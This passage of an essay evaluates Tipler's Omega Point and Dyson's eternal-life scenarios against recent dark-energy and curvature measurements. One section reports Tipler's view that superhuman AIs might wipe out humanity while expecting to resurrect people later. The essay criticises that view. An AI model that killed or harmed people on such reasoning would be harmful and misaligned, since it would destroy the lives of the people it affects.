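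Steering looks at least as hard. Chaos amplifies small mistakes as well as small pushes. Life would have to act together across the whole universe, and light can circle an axis only once while that axis shrinks by a factor of 70. Each region would therefore often have to act before it could learn what had gone wrong on the far side. The risk of failure would also have to keep falling fast enough from one cycle to the next, as it would for Dyson's alarm clock, though that clock has to wake only one society.

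Tipler replied in 1994 that life must steer the universe to survive. That gives life a reason to try, but it doesn't show that life would succeed. He has since offered a proof, based on unitarity, that the laws of physics require life to succeed.

Oppy also doubts that this would count as immortality. He argues that even if life lasted until the final singularity, it would still end with the universe. That is true measured in clock time, but a mind that met Tipler's conditions would never have a last thought, because infinitely many more would follow any thought it had. Anyone who accepts subjective time as the right measure, as Dyson also did, should count that as living for ever.

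Tipler tried to connect the theory to experiments by predicting a mass of 185 GeV (a unit of energy also used for particle masses) for the top quark and 220 GeV for the Higgs boson, each give or take 20. The astronomer Donald York, in *Something to Offend Everyone* (1995), reports that two groups at Fermilab had confirmed the top quark value, although Tipler already knew from indirect evidence that it was below 200. The Higgs boson, which physicists at CERN found in 2012, has a mass of about 125 GeV, far below his range. Oppy had already argued that successful predictions would prove little, because particles could have those masses in a universe with no Omega Point.

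York also points out that Tipler uses the word "proof" freely but admits near the end of the book that the basic theory is unproved. Tipler wrote there that he did not yet believe in the Omega Point, and that the only evidence for it so far was its theoretical beauty.

### The mind at the end, and whether it would be good

Tipler expects life to converge as the universe shrinks, whereas Dyson hoped for endless variety among minds that lived far apart and thought slowly. In Tipler's account, minds stay in closer and closer contact, think faster and faster, and together take control of all matter and energy. He describes the outcome as omnipresent, omnipotent and omniscient, and identifies the Omega Point with God.

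Oppy points out that the Omega Point is a boundary of space and time, not a place or moment within them. Knowledge may grow without limit as life approaches it, but that does not mean that anything at the Omega Point knows everything. At every moment before the end, life has stored only a finite amount of information, so any mind that raises the dead would have to be finite, however enormous.

Tipler expects future minds to bring back the dead by simulating them. If a person is a program, as he holds, running an exact copy would bring the person back. Future minds might try to recover the details of each life from old light, but Tipler admits that much of that information may be lost. His alternative is to simulate every possible person. The 10¹⁵ bits of memory that he allots to a human being can be in roughly 10 to the power of 3 × 10¹⁴ different states. Because that number is finite, a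 civilisation with unlimited computing power would eventually simulate them all. It would also create an immense number of people who had never lived.

Oppy does not accept that the copies would be us. He argues that a perfect simulation of a person only represents that person, just as a simulation of flesh and blood contains no flesh or blood. Even if he is wrong and minds are programs, a copy that a computer reached by running through every possibility would match a dead person exactly but have no causal connection to them. Whether an exact match is enough to make the copy that person is a question about personal identity that more computing power does not answer.

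Oppy also asks why the owners of the computers would bother to resurrect anyone. In a 1997 lecture, *Modern Cosmology*, the German theologian Wolfhart Pannenberg, who was sympathetic to Tipler, agrees with him that the motive is selfless love, but adds that there is no "compelling" necessity for the resurrection. That view suits a theologian who believes that God acts freely, but it is less useful to someone who wants to derive the resurrection from physics.

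Tipler (2012) later applied the same reasoning to artificial intelligence in *Inevitable Existence and Inevitable Goodness of the Singularity*. He argues that the laws of physics guarantee superhuman machine intelligence, which he calls the Singularity, and that it will be good because no life can survive without it. He also argues that science and rationality contain an ethical system that will stop AIs from destroying humanity, even if they want to.

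His answer to Horgan twelve years later was less reassuring. He said that life will need superhuman AIs because humans in their present form could not survive once the universe has shrunk below the Planck length. These machines could wipe out humanity, but they would think of this as "putting us on ice until they've sorted things out", because they would know enough physics to realise that they could bring everyone back. Tipler said that anyone who kills a person and can resurrect them has a moral obligation to resurrect them.

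Even if Tipler is entirely right about the collapse, machines that never thought about the human dead could have the unlimited energy, unbroken contact and growing memory that life near the end would need. They might learn from physics that they could resurrect us, but that would not make them want to, and believing that death was reversible could make them more willing to kill. The survival of life in general also does not make superhuman AI good for human beings, who might not be part of the life that survives.

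Tipler therefore needs a moral premise as well as the physics. Frank Birtel, a mathematician at Tulane who admired Tipler's 1994 book, observes in *Contributions of Tipler's Omega Point Theory* (1995) that the book mostly neglects ethics. In 2012 Tipler tried to supply the premise by arguing that the distinction between facts and values is nonsense. But Oppy lists an opposing claim from the 1994 book, that nobody can derive an imperative sentence from a declarative one.

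## Which universe we live in, and what that does to each argument

Dyson expected astronomers to find out soon whether the universe is open or closed. In 1998, two independent teams instead discovered that its expansion is speeding up. They had been using exploding stars of nearly uniform brightness to measure how quickly gravity slows the expansion. The teams' leaders won the 2011 Nobel Prize in Physics. Cosmologists attribute the acceleration to dark energy, which makes up about 68 per cent of the matter and energy in the universe, according to *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026).

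### Shape no longer decides fate

In the simple models of 1979, a closed universe collapses and an open one expands for ever. Dark energy breaks that link, as the equation for the expansion rate shows. In units where the speed of light is 1, it is

(ȧ/a)² = 8πGρ/3 − k/a²

Here a is the scale of the universe, set to 1 today, and ȧ is how fast it grows. G is Newton's gravitational constant and ρ is the density of everything in the universe. The number k is positive if the universe is closed, zero if it is flat and negative if it is open.

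As the universe grows, the density of matter falls as 1/a³, but the curvature term falls only as 1/a². In a closed universe that contains only matter, the two terms eventually cancel, and the expansion stops.

A cosmological constant is dark energy whose density never changes. If it is positive and large enough, the right-hand side never reaches zero, so even a closed universe expands for ever. If it is negative, the right-hand side reaches zero once matter has thinned out enough, and the universe then collapses whatever its shape. The philosopher Vaas (2006), in *Dark Energy and Life's Ultimate Future*, recalls that cosmologists spent decades trying to measure the present expansion rate and how fast it was slowing, because they thought these would determine the universe's future. By the time they had measured both well, neither was much help in predicting the far future.

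### A lowest temperature for Dyson's society

A positive cosmological constant makes distances grow exponentially. Krauss and Starkman calculated that every observer ends up inside an event horizon about 18 billion light-years away. As galaxies outside our local supercluster drift towards the horizon, the light we receive from them will be increasingly stretched. In 150 billion years it will be stretched by a factor of 5,000. In a little over two trillion years the factor will exceed 10⁵³, enough to make even a gamma ray's wavelength longer than the distance to the horizon.

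Continued acceleration of the universe's expansion would end both the sky full of galaxies and the radio links between distant societies that Dyson envisaged. It would also limit life to a finite supply of energy. Dyson designed his scheme to run on a finite supply, so this limit is less serious than the problem of heat, which is fatal to the scheme.

Stephen Hawking calculated in the 1970s that the horizon of a black hole gives off faint thermal radiation. The horizon of an accelerating universe does too. If dark energy is constant, the temperature of that universe's horizon radiation never falls. For the measured amount of dark energy, the standard formula gives about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ K, a few times lower than the figure in Vaas's article. The cosmic background radiation will cool to that temperature in a little over a trillion years.

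Dyson's society has to stay warmer than its surroundings to get rid of waste heat, so it can never cool below this minimum, θ_min. By his own rules, each moment of consciousness then costs at least kQθ_min, where Q is the society's complexity. A store of energy E therefore pays for at most

E/(kQθ_min)

moments, however long the society hibernates. If a society as complex as present-day humanity could turn the entire mass of the Sun into energy, it would have about 10⁶⁷ moments. That is as much experience as we would have in 10⁵⁹ years at our present pace, but it is finite.

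A refrigerator can keep the society colder than its surroundings, but pumping the heat out takes at least as much energy as the society saves by being colder. The dust cloud fails too, because it gains new states only by cooling and spreading out, and it can't do either without limit. Freese and Kinney, who otherwise reject the argument that life must run out of states, accept it for this kind of universe.

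Vaas mentions that random fluctuations could still occasionally keep a civilisation supplied with usable energy, so in a large enough universe some civilisation would, by luck, outlast any given date. But the odds of this fall so steeply with time that no civilisation could plan on it.

Freese and Kinney showed that Dyson's scheme can work even in a universe that accelerates for ever, as long as dark energy thins out fast enough. They describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, which is exactly −1 for a cosmological constant. If w stays fixed at any value above −1, the temperature of the horizon falls as 1/t. Dyson's society cools more slowly, as t^(−p) with p between 1/3 and 1/2, so it can always get rid of its heat.

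They also considered dark energy that comes from a slowly changing field φ, with energy proportional to φⁿ for some negative n. The horizon then cools as t to the power −|n/(4 − n)|, which is fast enough only if n is below −2. Dyson's prospects therefore depend on whether dark energy is exactly constant, which no measurement can establish. Astronomers can show that w differs from −1, but if they find no difference, they can only narrow the range of values it might have.

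Dyson made a concession about digital life in 2001, but Freese and Kinney reported a year later that he still disagreed with Krauss and Starkman about whether the basic scheme was sound.

### Tipler's mistake and his proof

Tipler agrees that life could not survive a permanent cosmological constant. He and Barrow argued this in a 1986 book, and in 2007 Tipler accepted that his theory is false if the expansion never stops accelerating.

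Tipler's 1994 book had predicted a period of acceleration, but during the universe's collapse. He got that timing by assuming an unusual connection between gravity and the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass. In 2024 he told Horgan that this assumption was nonsense and that getting the timing wrong was "the worst mistake of my life". But he now thinks he can prove that the universe won't expand for ever.

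The proof relies on unitarity, the rule of quantum mechanics that a complete present state fixes both past and future, so that information is never lost. It has four steps:

1. Black holes slowly evaporate by giving off Hawking's radiation. If one evaporated completely, it would destroy the information about whatever had fallen in, which unitarity forbids.
2. In a universe that expands for ever, every black hole would evaporate completely. The universe must therefore end first, and general relativity allows it to end only in a final singularity.
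3. A quantum limit called the Bekenstein bound restricts how much information a region can hold. If the final singularity had event horizons, the bound would force the entropy of the universe down to zero, but the second law of thermodynamics says that entropy cannot decrease. There are therefore no event horizons, so space is closed and the universe ends in a single point.
4. Left to itself, a universe would be infinitely unlikely to lose its event horizons. The second law rules out such an unlikely outcome, so life must be there to bring it about.

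At a conference, Martin Rees objected to the first step, saying that he and many other physicists did not accept Hawking's argument that evaporation destroys information. Tipler replied that they still had to explain how the information gets out, and that every explanation except his own needed new laws of physics.

That reply is weaker now. Hawking conceded in 2004 that the information survives. Since 2019, several groups of theorists have calculated in simplified models that the entropy of the radiation rises and then falls, as it should if the information comes out. They used existing methods for combining gravity with quantum mechanics. They have not shown how any particular piece of information escapes, so the problem is not fully solved. But if these calculations are right, black holes can evaporate completely without violating unitarity, and Tipler's second step gives no reason for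 the universe to end.

*Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (Ngo, October 2026) considers the idea that the universe might end before evaporating black holes produce a contradiction. Ngo explains that the contradiction appears well before a black hole disappears, at the Page time, when it has lost half its entropy and about 29 per cent of its mass. From then on, unitarity requires new radiation to be linked by quantum entanglement to the radiation that left earlier. But general relativity implies that crossing the horizon is uneventful, which requires the new radiation to be entangled with the inside of the black hole instead, and it cannot be fully entangled with both.

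Ngo conjectures that the universe will end before even its smallest black hole reaches its Page time. The black holes that astronomers have found would take between 10⁶⁷ and 10⁹⁷ years to reach theirs, so almost any collapse would come first. Small black holes left over from the big bang would get there much sooner, because the Page time is proportional to the cube of the mass. If the universe lasts 35 billion years, as in Ngo's example, the conjecture requires that none started with less than about 7.5 × 10¹⁴ grams, roughly the mass of a small asteroid. The conjecture would fail if astronomers found gravitational waves from the formation of lighter ones.

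This gives Tipler only limited support. Ngo offers a conjecture and a way to test it, not a proof that the universe must end. The collapse in Ngo's paper destroys everything, and life plays no part in it.

Tipler's fourth step would fail even if the first three were sound. He argues that once life is guiding the collapse, the absence of horizons becomes the most probable outcome, because life needs it to survive. But that assumes life succeeds, which is what he is trying to prove.

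### Could life switch off the acceleration?

For the universe to collapse, its expansion must first stop accelerating, and Tipler thinks life will make that happen. He says the Higgs field contributes a huge negative cosmological constant, and a positive one of almost the same size offsets it. He assumes that the two would cancel exactly if the Higgs field were in its lowest energy state. He argues that the field isn't in that state, because the universe contains more matter than antimatter, and that the small difference between the two constants is the dark energy we observe.

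Fusing hydrogen into helium releases only 0.7 per cent of the hydrogen's mass as energy. Tipler predicts that future civilisations will meet their need for energy by learning to convert all of the mass, reversing the process that created matter in the early universe. In his account, as the matter disappears, the Higgs field settles and dark energy fades, which allows a closed universe to collapse.

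By Tipler's own figures, the quantities that almost cancel leave a remainder of only about one part in 10⁵⁵ of each, so the mechanism depends heavily on the assumption that they would otherwise cancel exactly. He told Horgan that an apparatus paid for by the investor Peter Thiel had repeatedly detected an effect he predicts in the background radiation. Even if others confirm the effect, that would not show that destroying matter turns off dark energy.

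The acceleration also limits how far life can travel. Tipler calculates that our descendants could reach only places now within about 10 billion light-years, but his argument requires the matter to disappear everywhere. He concludes that the laws of physics require other intelligent species, roughly one in each region of that size. Tipler also thinks that intelligence almost never evolves. He reconciles the two views by saying that evolution only looks random to us, and that the final state of the universe requires these species to appear.

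### What the newest measurements show

The best current evidence on dark energy comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which is mapping almost 50 million galaxies from a telescope in Arizona. Sound waves in the early universe left a typical spacing between galaxies, and astronomers use this spacing as a ruler to work out how fast the universe was expanding at different times.

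Adame, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *DESI DR2 Results IV*, published the team's newest results in August. They added measurements of hydrogen gas from when the universe was less than a third of its present size. To test whether dark energy changes, they let w vary with the scale a:

w = w₀ + w_a(1 − a)

A cosmological constant has w₀ = −1 and w_a = 0. The table gives their results, with the strength of the preference for dark energy that changes over time in standard deviations (σ).

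| Data | w₀ | w_a | Preference for change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DESI and background radiation | −0.54 (+0.19, −0.21) | −1.39 (+0.61, −0.50) | 2.7σ |
| The same, plus supernovae | −0.821 ± 0.054 | −0.65 ± 0.20 | 3.2σ |

If dark energy were constant, a result as strong as 3.2σ would turn up by chance about once in 700 tries. Physicists usually require 5σ before claiming a discovery. The evidence is also weaker than it was in 2025, when some combinations of data gave 4.2σ. Part of the drop came from a recalibration of one set of supernovae, and the new hydrogen measurements moved the DESI result slightly further towards constant dark energy. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Study of dynamical dark energy*, tried five formulas for w with three sets of supernovae and found preferences for changing dark energy of between 2.1σ and 3.7σ. Lea (2026) reports in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and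 discover that dark energy may be evolving* that a catalogue of almost 3,000 supernovae also points to a change in dark energy.

Cosmologists disagree about what to make of this. Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, told Schilling that she is "very convinced" that the expansion differs from what the standard model predicts. George Efstathiou of Cambridge thinks the DESI team has misinterpreted its data.

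Weakening dark energy would not necessarily lead to a collapse. Ngo points out that if the DESI formula continues to hold, the density of dark energy will fall towards zero but stay positive. Matter would then dominate again, and the expansion would keep slowing without ever stopping. This would help Dyson's argument, because there would no longer be a minimum temperature and the background radiation would cool faster than his society needs to cool. Tipler's argument requires either that dark energy become negative, or that the universe be closed and dark energy fade enough for gravity to reverse the expansion.

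Measurements of the universe's curvature don't favour Tipler's closed universe either. Cosmologists describe curvature with a number, Ω_K, which is positive for an open universe and negative for a closed one. Assuming that dark energy is constant, Adame and colleagues find 0.0021 ± 0.0011 from DESI and background radiation data, and 0.0022 ± 0.0010 when they add supernova data. Both results lean slightly towards an open universe, but they are close enough to zero that space could be flat.

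*Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of the Planck satellite's background radiation data that favoured a closed universe at more than 3σ, but treats that result as an outlier because most other measurements agree with a flat universe. *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe* (2026) notes that recent data mildly favour an open universe. A very large closed universe would look almost flat to us, so these measurements cannot rule one out.

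### A collapse in 20 billion years

Some physicists predict a collapse. Luu, Qiu and Tye (2025), in *The Lifespan of our Universe*, treat dark energy as the sum of a negative cosmological constant and the energy of a very light hypothetical field called an axion. In their model, the expansion held the field in place early on, so the field's energy acted like a positive constant. The field is now rolling towards lower energy. Once it has lost enough, the negative constant will outweigh the energy that remains and make the universe collapse.

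In the best fit, the axion field contributes 2.33 times today's total density, the cosmological constant −1.61 times and matter 0.28 times. The universe grows for about another 11 billion years, to 1.69 times its present scale, then collapses. It lasts 33.3 billion years in all, of which about 20 billion remain.

These dates are far from certain. Using the average values from Luu and colleagues' fit instead of the best-fit values gives a total lifespan of 40.3 billion years. Their data also allow a cosmological constant of zero, in which case the universe never collapses. They also relied on the 4.2σ result, which has since weakened. Murai and Takahashi (2025), in *Why w ≠ -1?*, studied a similar model because string theory, a proposed theory of all the forces, produces negative cosmological constants much more readily than positive ones. That makes the model worth considering, but it is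 not evidence that our universe has a negative constant.

Dyson's society would burn in such a collapse, unless it could break the universe open. Tipler would get his final singularity, and no black hole made from a star would have time to evaporate. But the model assumes that space is flat, and in the simple models a flat universe is infinite, so life could never fill it and light could never travel round it. A signal could cross only a limited distance before the end, so every observer would have an event horizon. Luu and colleagues think the universe may end in giant black holes, which would also have horizons.

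Tipler's argument also requires life to make the universe collapse unevenly. Vaas doubts life could do this if dark energy drives the collapse, because dark energy may be a uniform property of space that, unlike matter, nobody can move or concentrate.

A closed universe with the same timetable would still end too soon. If Ω_K were −0.001, almost three standard deviations below the DESI result, the far side of the universe would now be about 1,400 billion light-years away. Life has to fill the universe by about the time the expansion stops, and in 11 billion years even light could reach only places now less than 11 billion light-years away. Several hundred thousand civilisations would have to arise separately and each fill its own region. They would then have to steer the collapse together, though most could never have exchanged a signal. In Tipler's 1994 simulation, life had 10¹⁸ years to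 spread, about 30 million times the lifespan of this closed universe.
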